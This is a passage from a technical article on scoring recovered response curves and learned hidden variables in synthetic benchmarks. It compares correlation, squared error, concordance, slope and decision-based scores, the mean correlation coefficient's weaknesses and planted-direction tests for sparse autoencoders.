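The reported scores rule out some failures. Against the threshold function, a straight line cannot score above 0.943 on any evenly spaced grid centred on zero (the maximum is at u = 1/3). The worst of the 15 runs scored 0.961, so the method found something other than a straight line. For the sign-changing function, a straight line could score 0.977 only on a grid reaching beyond ±2.6.

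A score of 0.977 would also prove that the estimated curve reverses, falling somewhere on the grid, but only if L is below about 1.68. At that value, the best curve without a reversal scores exactly 0.977, and on a wider grid such a curve can still score that high.

For a normal distribution, the 2nd and 98th percentiles lie 2.05 standard deviations from the mean. If the researchers put the standardised grid values directly into the formula for g, L is about 2.05, and curves without a reversal can score up to 0.987. If they first converted the values back to the original units, L depends on the noise. At the noise levels given in the study, from 0.2 to 0.5, L would be between about 1.6 and 2.0, and the highest score possible without a reversal would be between 0.97 and 0.99. The reported score lies inside that range, so it is not enough to tell whether the curves reverse.

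The threshold result is weaker still, because an ordinary saturating curve scores about the same. The two scores of 0.996 are good evidence of a curve that rises and then levels off, but they don't show where it levels off.

The method may still have recovered the thresholds and reversals. The study also plots the recovered curves, and Kuskova and colleagues describe a flat region around zero followed by sharp activation for the threshold mechanism, and a reversal in slope for the sign-changing one. If the plots show these features, they are better evidence than the correlations, because a reader can see where the curve is flat and where it turns. An appendix describes one recovered threshold curve as a "smooth approximation" of the true function, which suggests that the method found the flat region but blurred the jump. A correlation of 0.968 is compatible with that description, but also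 with a curve that has no flat region.

The plots are less useful for judging the size of the effects. In the appendix figure, the researchers rescaled the true curve to match the estimate before drawing it, which removed any difference in size between the two.

There is a specific reason to worry about size here, which is the penalty on contributions. Suppose that X's contribution is the only one and that the network can take any shape. Where the true effect is m, training then chooses the contribution c that minimises

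(m − c)² + λ|c|

The answer is m moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if m is within λ/2 of zero. *Asymptotically Efficient Data-adaptive Penalized Shrinkage Estimation with Application to Causal Inference* (2025) describes the same kind of fixed shift for penalised estimates in general. The study sets λ to 0.15, so with the original NAVAR loss the shift is 0.075 standard deviations of the outcome. A threshold function with values of −1, 0 and 1 would become −0.925, 0 and 0.925. The nonzero effects would be 7.5% too small, but r would still be exactly 1 because correlation ignores scale.

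The lasso penalises coefficients instead of contributions, and its bias towards zero is greatest for variables with large true effects, according to *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026). NAVAR's training also uses weight decay, a second penalty that favours small weights, and dropout, which switches off random units. Either could shrink the curves further or round off sharp corners.

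The researchers could have checked this by comparing the standard deviation of g(X), in the model's units, with the edge scores of about 0.63, since the simulation records g(X) at every step. In another paper, from June 2026, they did use a score that depends on size.

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, extended NAVAR so that one variable can change the effect of another, and scored the recovered functions by L² error, which is based on squared differences from the true functions. With 25,000 time steps or more, the model identified the right interacting variables in all five runs. But even with 100,000 steps, one recovered function had an error of 0.27, only slightly lower than the 0.31 in the shortest series.

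### Setting all lags or only one

The study defines the influence of X on Y as the average contribution of X at times when its latest value is x, but its estimator sets every lag of X to x. Kuskova and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities differ. They prefer the estimator's version because it gives one curve per variable and corresponds to holding X at a new level, which they consider more relevant to policy. They expect the two to be close when the latest lag matters most.

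When a model responds to changes in X, setting every lag of X to x can give a very different response curve from setting only the latest lag. Suppose X's contribution is X_{t−1} − X_{t−2}, its latest change. Setting both lags to x gives a flat line at zero, while setting only the latest lag gives a line of slope 1. The study's definition, which averages the contribution over times when X_{t−1} is x, gives a third curve. If X carries over 60% of its value from one step to the next, with normally distributed shocks, then X_{t−2} averages 0.6x at those times, so the slope is 0.4.

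In the synthetic system, the true function avoids this problem. Once Y's own past is known, only X_{t−1} affects Y, so setting that lag alone or all the lags together gives g(x). The fitted model, however, also responds to older lags. When the researchers trained a version with four lags on the threshold mechanism and varied one lag at a time, the latest lag had by far the largest effect, and the effect weakened with each older lag until it was nearly flat at the fourth. They attribute this to influence fading over time. But the formula gives the older lags no direct effect, so any response to them comes from the fitted model.

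A likely explanation is that the model used older values of X as a substitute for Y's past. Replacing Y_{t−1} in the formula with its own causes, and repeating the step, gives

Y_t = g(X_{t−1}) + 0.3 g(X_{t−2}) + 0.09 g(X_{t−3}) + … + noise

A model that relied on X alone would learn these weights, and its lag-aggregated curve would approach g(x)/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43 g(x). That is also the true effect of holding X at x for a long time and letting Y respond. So the correct curve is g(x) if Y's past is held fixed and 1.43 g(x) if it also responds to X. The two curves differ only in scale, so we cannot tell from r which one the method recovered.

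Setting all lags at once also creates histories that hardly ever occur in the data. When X is 2, it falls on average to 1.2 at the next step. Staying at 2 would require a shock of +0.8 at every step, and even one shock that large is rare when the noise level is 0.3. The researchers keep x within the observed range of X, but eight consecutive values at the edge of that range are still far from anything in the network's training data.

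### The same method on democracy data

Kuskova and colleagues then applied the method to 139 countries, each with 35 years of data on 16 aspects of democracy. They looked closely at four influences on clean elections, with edge scores of about 0.1 or 0.2. The curve for legislative constraints on the government rose steeply from low to moderate levels and then flattened out. There is no known function to check such a curve against. Several inputs are also closely related, including freedom of expression and freedom of association, which have a correlation of 0.92. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) warns that with correlated predictors, a large causal score may reflect variation that other variables explain equally well. It therefore removes each relationship from the fitted model and tests whether the forecasts get worse.

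The researchers also drew separate curves for countries with low, middle and high scores on clean elections, and interpreted the differences as evidence that influence depends on the level of democracy. By the study's own formula, each curve is f_X(x, …, x) minus the average contribution of X in that group, so in an additive model the three curves can differ only in height. The confidence bands come from resampling the time windows over which the researchers average, and without retraining the model, this too can only move a curve up or down.

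A wider survey of 50 relationships classified 43 of the curves (86%) as monotone, meaning that they rise or fall almost throughout, and 49 (98%) as showing a "regime reversal", in which the direction of influence changes. At least 42 curves received both labels, because the survey counted a reversal whenever a curve crossed zero. The curves show the change from the ordinary prediction, so a steadily rising line is negative at low values of x and positive at high ones. It crosses zero even though a higher x always means a higher prediction. Kuskova and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary for general readers that effects "reverse direction" in more fragile democracies. To support that claim, they would have to show that the slope changes sign, as it does in their sign-changing function.

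## Scores that register size, sign and location

Correlation does not measure whether a recovered curve has the right size, and it can be high even when the curve rises and falls in the wrong places. Other scores can detect these errors, but each misses some errors too.

### Squared error and R squared

Mean squared error (MSE) reflects errors in size and offset, but not how the errors are spread along the curve. A gap of 0.2 at every grid point gives an MSE of 0.04, and so does a gap of 2 on 1% of the grid with a perfect match everywhere else. MSE also does not depend on the sign of the gaps, so an estimate that is 0.2 too high scores the same as one that is 0.2 too low.

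For continuous curves, integrated squared error uses the area under the squared gap instead of an average over grid points, so a constant gap of 0.2 over inputs from −2 to 2 gives 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. *Learning Counterfactual Representations for Estimating Individual Dose-Response Curves* (Schwab, Linhardt and colleagues, 2019) uses this area directly, while *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (Stith, Barath and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the width of the input range. Without the division, the score depends on the units of the input, so recording doses in milligrams instead of grams makes it 1,000 times larger.

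An MSE is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the true curve varies. R² supplies this context by dividing by the variance of the true curve:

R² = 1 − MSE/s_g²

A perfect estimate has an R² of 1, a flat line at the correct average scores 0, and anything worse than that line scores below 0. In the earlier example with five grid points, the estimate 3x² had an MSE of 0.700 against a true variance of 0.175, so its R² is 1 − 4 = −3. For a given true curve and grid, R² ranks estimates in the same order as MSE. Like correlation, it is undefined if the true curve is flat.

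Unfortunately, two different scores share this name. Suppose we plot the estimated value at each grid point against the true value. If the estimate is perfect, every point lies on the identity line, the 45-degree line through the origin. The R² above measures gaps from that line. The other version, refitted R², measures gaps from the best straight line through the points. It equals r², so it gives 3x² a perfect score of 1 and can never be negative. (It has legitimate uses in tests on learned hidden variables.)

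Asanuma builds a formula from a tree of operations, with a gate between 0 and 1 at each node that controls how much that node's operation contributes. Rounding each gate to 0 or 1 after training gives a clean formula, but for one relationship it reduced R² from 0.67 to −0.94, so the squared error rose from 0.33 to 1.94 times the variance of the outcome. The rounded formula was much worse than a constant prediction, which a refitted R² could not have shown. Asanuma avoided this by sharpening the gates gradually during training.

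### Concordance correlation

Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, introduced a score for checking whether two sets of readings of the same quantity agree. It measures how closely the pairs of readings follow the identity line. For a true curve g and an estimate h, it is

concordance = 2·r·s_g·s_h / [s_g² + s_h² + (mean of h − mean of g)²]

The score is 1 only if the curves are identical, and −1 if the estimate is the true curve flipped about its mean. It equals r if the curves have the same mean and standard deviation, and any difference in either brings it closer to zero.

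Concordance gives the same score to estimates that are too large or too small by the same factor. If the estimate is t times the true curve and both have mean zero, r is 1 and the concordance is 2t/(1 + t²), so a half-size curve and a double-size curve both score 0.80. MSE is based on the difference between the estimate and the true curve, so it is four times as large for the double-size curve as for the half-size one.

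Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient…*, worked out how concordance and MSE are related. The denominator above equals MSE + 2·r·s_g·s_h, so

concordance = 2·r·s_g·s_h / (2·r·s_g·s_h + MSE)

The same MSE can therefore go with different concordances, depending on the covariance r·s_g·s_h. For a given MSE, concordance is highest when the estimate exaggerates the true curve and lowest when it shrinks it. For example, estimates at 0.5 and 1.5 times the true curve have the same MSE, but their concordances are 0.80 and 0.92. An estimate at 1.6 times the true curve has a higher MSE than the one at 0.5 times, but also a higher concordance, 0.90.

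When an estimate's shape is imperfect, MSE is lowest if the estimate has less spread than the true curve, whereas concordance is highest if the two spreads are equal. A researcher who chooses a method by MSE may therefore end up with flatter curves than one who chooses by concordance.

If the estimated curve is flat but the true curve is not, concordance is 0, whereas the correlation r is undefined. If the true curve is flat, every estimate that isn't flat also has a concordance of 0, so concordance cannot distinguish a negligible false effect, such as 0.01x, from a serious one, such as 5x.

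### Three estimates of the sign-changing function

The sign-changing function from the time-series study equals −x between −0.6 and 0.6 and x elsewhere. Kuskova and colleagues scored their estimates of it only by Pearson correlation. Consider three possible estimates on a fine, even grid from −2 to 2:

- Estimate A is the true curve at half its size.
- Estimate B is zero between −0.6 and 0.6 and equal to x elsewhere.
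- Estimate C is the straight line x.

The true curve has a variance of 4/3, the average of x² over the grid. A's gap is half the true curve everywhere, so its MSE is a quarter of 4/3, or 0.333. B's gap is x in the middle and zero elsewhere, so its MSE over the whole grid is 0.6³/3 ÷ 2 = 0.036. C's gap in the middle is twice as large as B's, so its MSE is four times as large.

| Score | A: half size | B: flat middle | C: straight line |
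|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| MSE | 0.333 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| R² against the identity line | 0.750 | 0.973 | 0.892 |
| R² after refitting | 1 | 0.973 | 0.895 |
| Concordance | 0.800 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| Sign of the estimate | Correct throughout | Zero on 30% of the grid | Wrong on 30% of the grid |

Correlation ranks the estimates A, B, C from best to worst, while MSE and concordance, the two scores that take account of size, rank them B, C, A. Estimate A comes last on those two scores even though it is the only one with the reversal the function is named after.

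A low MSE therefore does not show that a method found the reversal. B has the lowest MSE of the three but never falls. As explained in the previous section, no curve without a reversal can come closer to this function than B, so an MSE below 0.036 would prove that an estimate falls somewhere. But a researcher would have to calculate that limit for each function and grid, and without it could mistake an R² of 0.973 for a success.

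Verbal labels for concordance don't help here. The statistics program MedCalc reproduces a scale on which a concordance below 0.90 is "poor", 0.90 to 0.95 is "moderate" and 0.95 to 0.99 is "substantial". On that scale, the half-size curve with the correct reversal is poor, the straight line is moderate, and the curve with the flat middle is substantial.

### Signs, slopes and locations

The simplest way to check direction is to compute the share of grid points where the estimate and the true curve have the same sign. This share doesn't measure size, because it stays the same when the estimate is multiplied by a positive factor or distorted in any other way that doesn't change its sign at any point. A sign error where the effect is tiny also counts as much as one where it is large.

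*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) describes GVAR, a neural network method that aims to find which time series influence which and, as a separate goal, the sign of each influence (positive or negative).

The claim of widespread reversals in the democracy data came from confusing the sign of a curve's height with the sign of its slope. Moving a curve up or down can change the sign of its height at many points but never changes its slope. To check whether an effect reverses, a researcher should therefore compare the signs of the slopes.

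Slope error is the average gap between the estimated and true slopes. Away from the two jumps at ±0.6, the sign-changing function has a slope of −1 in the middle and 1 elsewhere. Estimate A is off by 0.5 everywhere. B is off by 1 on 30% of the grid and C by 2 on the same 30%, so their slope errors are 0.3 and 0.6. This gives a third ranking, from best to worst, of B, A, C. Slope error combines errors of size and direction, which the sign of the slope would separate, so it ranks B above A even though B misses the reversal.

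Slope scores can expose errors that barely affect MSE. Suppose the true curve is x and the estimate is x + 0.05 sin(40x), which adds small, rapid ripples. The MSE is only 0.00125, but the estimated slope is 1 + 2 cos(40x), which swings between −1 and 3 and is negative over about a third of the range. Anyone who used this curve to predict the effect of a small increase in x would often get the direction wrong. If the ripples are only noise, measuring the slope over wider steps gives a more stable result. Slope scores also can't detect errors in a curve's overall height, and a jump has no finite slope to compare.

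Scores that compare curves point by point can be misleading about the location of a threshold. The threshold function in the time-series study is zero between −0.6 and 0.6, −1.6 below that range and 1.6 above it. Suppose one method recovers the three levels exactly but places the thresholds at ±0.8, while another finds no threshold and returns the best-fitting straight line, about 1.09x.

| Estimate | Pearson correlation | MSE | Error in the threshold's location |
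|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at ±0.8 | 0.926 | 0.256 | 0.2 |
| Straight line | 0.942 | 0.202 | No threshold |

The straight line scores better on both correlation and MSE. The first estimate is off by 1.6 on the 10% of the grid between the true and estimated thresholds, and neither score reflects that it has a threshold close to the true one. But the first estimate is clearly better for finding out whether a threshold exists and roughly where it is.

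To measure a location error, the researcher needs a rule for finding the feature on a curve that may be smooth. One rule places the threshold where the curve first reaches half the height it has at the right-hand end of the grid. This works well on a steep S-shaped curve, but it also places a threshold at x = 1 on the straight line, which has none. The researcher must therefore first check that the estimate has a threshold, for example by measuring how much it changes across the region that should be flat. A location score also ignores size, so a threshold function with steps of 0.1 instead of 1.6 would have no location error.

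### Scoring the decision

A researcher may care more about the decisions people make with the curve than about the curve itself. The simplest decision is whether to treat someone. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) gives the standard rule, which is to treat a person if the estimated effect for people like them is above zero. Under this rule, only the sign of the estimate affects the decision.

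*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) illustrates this with two models that estimate a treatment's effect on a person who would benefit from it. The first greatly overestimates the benefit. The second puts the effect slightly below zero, which is closer to the truth, so it has the smaller squared error but leads to the wrong decision. The paper gives a similar example from advertising. If a firm sends an offer to anyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1%, overestimating the effect on someone already above that threshold doesn't change the decision.

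They recommend judging such models by regret, which is how much worse the average outcome is under the model's decisions than under the best decisions. Suppose the sign-changing function gives the benefit of a treatment for a person with characteristic x. With perfect decisions, the average benefit over the grid is 0.5. Estimate A leads to the right decision for everyone, so its regret is 0. B estimates no effect in the middle, so people there go untreated, including those who would have benefited, and its regret is 0.045. C leads to the wrong decision for everyone in the middle, or 30% of people. Its regret is 0.09, only 18% of the possible benefit, because the effects in that region are small.

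Schwab and colleagues proposed three scores for estimated dose-response curves, which predict how each individual would respond to different doses of a treatment. The first is integrated squared error, averaged over individuals and treatments. The second, dosage policy error, takes the dose at which the estimated curve is highest and squares the difference between the true outcome at that dose and the best possible outcome. The third, policy error, makes the same comparison but lets the model choose the treatment as well as the dose. They added the second and third because a model that was accurate everywhere except around the best dose could have a low average error and still recommend poor doses. All three scores require the true curves, so Schwab and colleagues used real inputs with simulated outcomes. In one dataset, the inputs were the words in news articles, the treatment was the device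 used for reading, the dose was the reading time, and the outcome was the reader's opinion.

Dosage policy error can disagree with both correlation and MSE. In a small example, the true benefit rises up to dose 4 and then drops because of side effects.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Estimate P | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
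| Estimate Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

P matches the true curve exactly at five of the six doses. Its correlation with the curve is 0.87 and its MSE is 4.2, compared with 0.54 and 9.3 for Q. But P selects dose 5, where the true benefit is 6 and not the maximum of 10, so its dosage policy error is (10 − 6)² = 16. Q's error is zero because it selects dose 4, which has the maximum benefit.

Dosage policy error also differs from the error in the location of the peak. Doses 3 and 5 are each one step from the best dose, but recommending dose 3 would lose 1 unit of benefit, while recommending dose 5 would lose 4. Dosage policy error reflects this difference, as it should if the aim is to help patients.

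The main weakness of dosage policy error is that it ignores everything except the top of the estimated curve. Q gets a perfect score even though it shows a benefit of 5 at dose 0, where the true benefit is zero, and no difference between doses 0 and 3. The score also provides little information when the true curve only rises or only falls, because the best dose is then at one end and even a crude estimate may peak there. Stith and colleagues tested methods on a debt-forgiveness dataset in which every true curve was of this kind. A causal forest had a dosage policy error of zero, although its curve error was about 13 times that of their new model.

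Stith and colleagues still used integrated squared error (curve error) and dosage policy error as their two main scores in 2026, and their results show why both are needed. Their model, a neural network that estimates response curves for new datasets without retraining, had the best average rank for curve error but ranked fifth for dosage policy error. On data about the blood thinner warfarin, where the outcome was the distance from each patient's ideal dose, its curve error was 40.4, while that of an older method called ADMIT was 87.9. But ADMIT's dosage policy error was 0.10, while the new model's was 2.91. On this dataset, ADMIT would be better for recommending a dose, and the new model would be better for predicting the effects of other doses.

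### False effects on irrelevant inputs

Of the scores so far, only MSE properly checks for false effects, and a researcher who averages it over all inputs may miss them. A more direct score is the average absolute effect that a method assigns to decoys, which should be zero. But a method that reports no effect for any input gets a perfect score, so the researcher also has to score the inputs that do have effects.

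*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reports both. FADO is a neural network that takes a table of data and estimates, for each input, how much the average outcome would change if someone moved that input from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The estimate is in standard deviations of the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on synthetic tables and tested it on new ones from eleven kinds of generator, with 200 generating systems of each kind.

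Correlation was calculated across inputs instead of along a curve, so decoys count towards it. Even so, it was a poor guide to the size of false effects. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 on both linear systems and systems with a yes-or-no treatment, but the average false effect was 0.02 on the linear systems and 0.17 on the others, about eight times as large.

The kind of decoy matters too. In another test, Flaxman and colleagues took inputs from a real study, simulated the outcomes, and added up to four kinds of decoy. Three were pure noise, a proxy (correlated with a true cause) and a leak (computed from the outcome). They added the fourth, a noisy copy of a hidden cause, only to data that had such a cause. The table shows the average false effect for the first three on linear data without hidden causes. "Simple correlation" is calculated for each input separately,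 while regression fits all inputs together.

| Decoy | FADO | Simple correlation | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Proxy | 0.533 | 0.964 | 0.013 |
| Leak | 0.521 | 1.934 | 1.036 |

All three methods pass a test that uses only noise. Regression also handles the proxy well, because it includes the true cause too, but it does badly on the leak. FADO does best on the leak, although its false effect of half a standard deviation is still large. A single average over the three decoys would hide these differences.

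FADO also tends to underestimate real effects. In simple simulations where one input directly caused the outcome, the average true effect was 1.33 and the average estimate was 0.66. This shrinkage would not affect the correlation if it applied equally to every input, but it was uneven on measurements from a physical device, a tunnel with adjustable lights and sensors. The strongest real cause, the blue light, had an effect of 1.70 but an estimate of 0.66, while an infrared sensor with no effect had an estimate of 0.92. Someone using FADO to decide what to adjust would have started with the sensor. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not estimate effect sizes accurately, but in this test it also ranked the inputs incorrectly.

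Asanuma also reports correlation for shape and MSE for size, but they come from different experiments, so no curve in the paper has both scores. The high correlations came from an easy test with one input and little noise. The MSEs came from systems of ten variables, with simpler formulas available to the method.

One failed run, with an error of about 23,000, accounts for almost all of the older method's high average MSE. The new method's MSE was much lower, but Asanuma writes that in this test the method only partly captured curves that level off and did not reliably recover cosines. Asanuma therefore describes the result as evidence of stability, not faithful recovery.

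### Choosing a score

The best way to choose a score is to write down what the method is claimed to have recovered, imagine an estimate for which that claim is false, and pick a score that would be clearly worse for that estimate.

In the earlier blood-pressure drug example, the claim is about size, and the false estimate has the right shape but only a tenth of the effect. MSE, R² against the identity line and concordance would all detect the error, but correlation would not. If the claim is that the method finds the best dose, the false estimate peaks at the wrong dose, and dosage policy error measures how much worse the outcome is there than at the true best dose. If the claim is that the method ignores irrelevant inputs, the researcher needs decoys of the kinds likely to occur in real data.

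Estimate B is the main concern for the claim that an effect reverses, because it scores 0.986 on both correlation and concordance but has no reversal. A much simpler score, the change in the curve between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, would detect this error. The true curve changes by −1, estimate A by −0.5, B by 0 and C by +1. Of the three estimates, only A has the negative change that the claim requires.

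## When ignoring scale is justified

A recovery score should ignore exactly the differences between the estimate and the truth that the data cannot determine. Ignoring more gives wrong estimates high scores, while ignoring less penalises a method for missing something no method could have found. For the response curves of an additive model, the data leave only each curve's vertical offset undetermined. When a method has to infer hidden variables, the data often don't determine scale either, so correlation, which ignores both offset and scale, can be the right score.

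### What a mixture leaves open

Suppose two people speak at once and two microphones record them. If s₁ and s₂ are the voices, the recordings might be

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₁ + 3s₂

A method that has only the recordings must infer both the voices and the four mixing weights. If the first voice were twice as loud and its weights were 1 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 1, the recordings would be identical. They would also be identical if the first voice and its weights both changed sign, or if the two voices swapped labels. A method that returns −4s₂ and 0.5s₁ has therefore recovered the voices as well as the recordings allow. Its mean squared error would be large, but each output would have an absolute correlation of 1 with one of the voices.

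How much the data leave undetermined depends on what else the researcher can assume. If the two voices, s₁ and s₂, are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, then so are the mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and no amount of data can show which pair is the original. Each mixture has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with either voice. Refitted R² is the fair score here. It fits each true variable as a linear function of all the learned ones, and gives the mixtures a score of 1.

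Other theories allow a learned variable to be a nonlinear function of the hidden one. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a hidden variable as recovered if one learned variable is an invertible function of it, regardless of the learned variables' order. A learned variable equal to the cube of the hidden one meets this definition. If the hidden variable is normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between the two is 0.775, while Spearman's rank correlation is 1.

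| What the data leave open | A perfect answer for s₁ and s₂ | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Order, sign and scale | −4s₂ and 0.5s₁ | Pearson correlation after matching |
| Order, and any invertible distortion of each variable | s₂³ and s₁³ | Spearman's correlation after matching |
| Any invertible linear mixture | s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ | Refitted R² |

### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the usual way to compute a correlation after matching. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on inferring hidden variables. Of these, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used a score called DCI.

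Suppose the true variables z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, and a method returns two learned variables, A and B. The researcher starts by computing the correlation of every true variable with every learned one over the same samples:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| z₂ | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The researcher next drops the minus signs, because the data do not determine the sign, and pairs each true variable with a different learned variable so that the total correlation is as large as possible. Pairing z₁ with A and z₂ with B gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, while pairing z₁ with B and z₂ with A gives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The second pairing has the larger total even though it does not use the largest correlation in the table. MCC is the average over the chosen pairs, 1.3/2 = 0.65. With many variables, a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

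Each learned variable can be paired with only one true variable. Without this rule, both true variables could be paired with A, and the score would rise to 0.7 even though A cannot represent two separate variables.

### Correlated variables hide mixing

MCC rightly ignores order, sign and scale, but Joshi and colleagues show that it can still be badly wrong. They wrote their encoders, the functions that turn observations into learned variables, as formulas instead of training them, so any misleading result had to come from the score. Most tests used 1,000 samples, five true variables and five random seeds.

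They required that a score stay the same when the true variables become more correlated, drop only when the encoder loses information, not depend on the number of surplus learned variables, and be near zero for noise. None of the scores they examined met all four requirements.

Take an encoder that mixes two variables by adding half of the other to each:

A = z₁ + 0.5z₂, B = 0.5z₁ + z₂

Let both true variables have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ. The covariance of z₁ and A is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of A is 1 + 0.25 + ρ. Hence

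r = (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ)

The correlation of z₂ and B is the same, and this is the better pairing, so r is also the MCC.

| Correlation between z₁ and z₂ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.866 | 0.894 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

The encoder is the same in every column. If z₁ and z₂ almost always rise and fall together, adding half of z₂ to z₁ makes little visible difference in the data. But it matters a lot when someone changes z₂ alone, because A then moves by half as much even though z₁ has not moved. A researcher who compares two methods on two datasets could prefer one method only because its dataset had more correlated variables.

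R² doesn't have this problem, because z₁ equals (A − 0.5B)/0.75 at any correlation below 1, but for the same reason it can't detect mixing. To compute the disentanglement part of DCI, the researcher trains a predictor for each true variable and checks whether each learned variable is useful for predicting only one of them. In the tests, this score fell almost to zero after moderate mixing, so it barely distinguished a mixed encoder from a useless one. Because the true variables are known in a synthetic test, the researcher can also regress A on both of them. With enough data, the weights are 1 and 0.5 regardless of the correlation, and the 0.5 shows the mixing.

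### Missing and surplus variables

Another test used ten independent true variables, and the encoder kept some and dropped the rest. MCC was 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one, because the average covers only matched pairs. Dividing by the number of true variables instead would give 0.1 in that case. R² was close to the share of variables kept.

However, dropping a variable does not always lose information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so an encoder that returns only temperature and current loses no information.

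When one variable was the cube of another and the encoder dropped the cube, R² correctly stayed near 1. But when the dropped variable depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, R² fell as if information had been lost. MCC stayed at 1.0 throughout, so it did not distinguish harmless omissions from serious ones.

With surplus variables, MCC understates recovery when an encoder spreads one true variable over several learned ones. Suppose the true variable is an angle, spread evenly around a circle, and the encoder returns its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle exactly, but MCC matches each true variable with only one learned variable, and the sine has a correlation of only 0.78 with the angle, while the cosine has none. In the tests with spread-out variables, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two learned variables for each true one to about 0.65 with ten, although the true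 variables were fully recoverable throughout. DCI's disentanglement score was wrong in the opposite direction on a linear mixture, rising from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of learned variables went from 1.5 to 10 times the number of true ones.

### The score of pure noise

MCC is also too generous to noise, because it searches for the best match. As with decoys, chance correlations over n samples have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If a true variable has m learned variables to choose from, the largest of its m chance correlations is roughly

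√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. This agrees with the earlier figure for 100 decoys and 200 rows. Averaging over the true variables does not bring the score down, since each of them contributes its own lucky match. This is the noise floor, the baseline score that an encoder earns without containing any information.

Joshi and colleagues computed MCC on random numbers and report a score of 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. Their formula gives 0.48 for that case, a value that corresponds to ten variables and 20 samples. They attribute the gap to the small sizes, at which extreme correlations are more common than the formula assumes. That explanation seems incomplete, because the best of ten chance correlations with 20 samples is typically about 0.42. An average of 0.83 suggests a much smaller sample.

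They conclude that the ratio of learned variables to samples governs the noise floor and that MCC is unreliable once the ratio exceeds about 0.1. By their own formula, though, the ratio is a poor guide:

| Learned variables | Samples | Ratio | Approximate noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

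The number of samples matters far more than the number of variables, which enters only through its logarithm. In the last row, an MCC of 0.25 would be almost no evidence that the encoder had learned something, while 0.8 would be strong evidence. The safest course, which they also recommend, is to compute the score of a random encoder with the same numbers of variables and samples and report it next to the real one. R² stayed near zero for noise at every size they tried, because it measures how accurate predictions are on data that the predictor was not trained on.

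### Planted directions for sparse autoencoders

At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many researchers think that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a model represents far more concepts than an activation has entries. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find these directions by describing each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each multiplied by a number called a latent.

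A score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can ignore scale because a latent of 4 times a direction of length 1 gives the same result as a latent of 2 times the same direction scaled to length 2. The order of the directions is arbitrary too. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so a researcher who wants to score an SAE against them has to generate synthetic data from known directions.

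Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. To produce an activation, their program selects the active directions, gives each a random strength, and adds them up with a fixed offset. On average, 34 are active at once. Some are active almost half the time and others very rarely, and some tend to be active together.

The program also arranges 10,880 of the directions in 128 family trees. Each tree has 85 directions, with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two siblings are never active together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The SAEs in the standard test have 4,096 latents and train on 200 million activations without access to the planted directions.

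The benchmark's MCC uses the cosine between a learned and a planted direction instead of a correlation over samples. Suppose an SAE learns d₁ + 0.5d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are planted directions at right angles. The cosine between this mixture and d₁ is 1/√1.25 = 0.894, the same as the MCC of the uncorrelated mixture above. But the cosine doesn't depend on how often the two directions are active together, so it avoids the first weakness that Joshi and colleagues found.

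The noise floor is also low. For random directions, the formula uses the number of dimensions instead of the number of samples, so with 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions it gives √(2 log 16,384 / 768) = 0.16.

The score is still lenient in two ways. It averages only the 4,096 matched pairs, so an SAE could get a perfect score without finding three quarters of the planted directions. It also ignores sign, so a learned direction exactly opposite to a planted one would still count as a perfect match. The data do determine the sign, because the program never subtracts planted directions, and a typical SAE likewise allows no negative latents.

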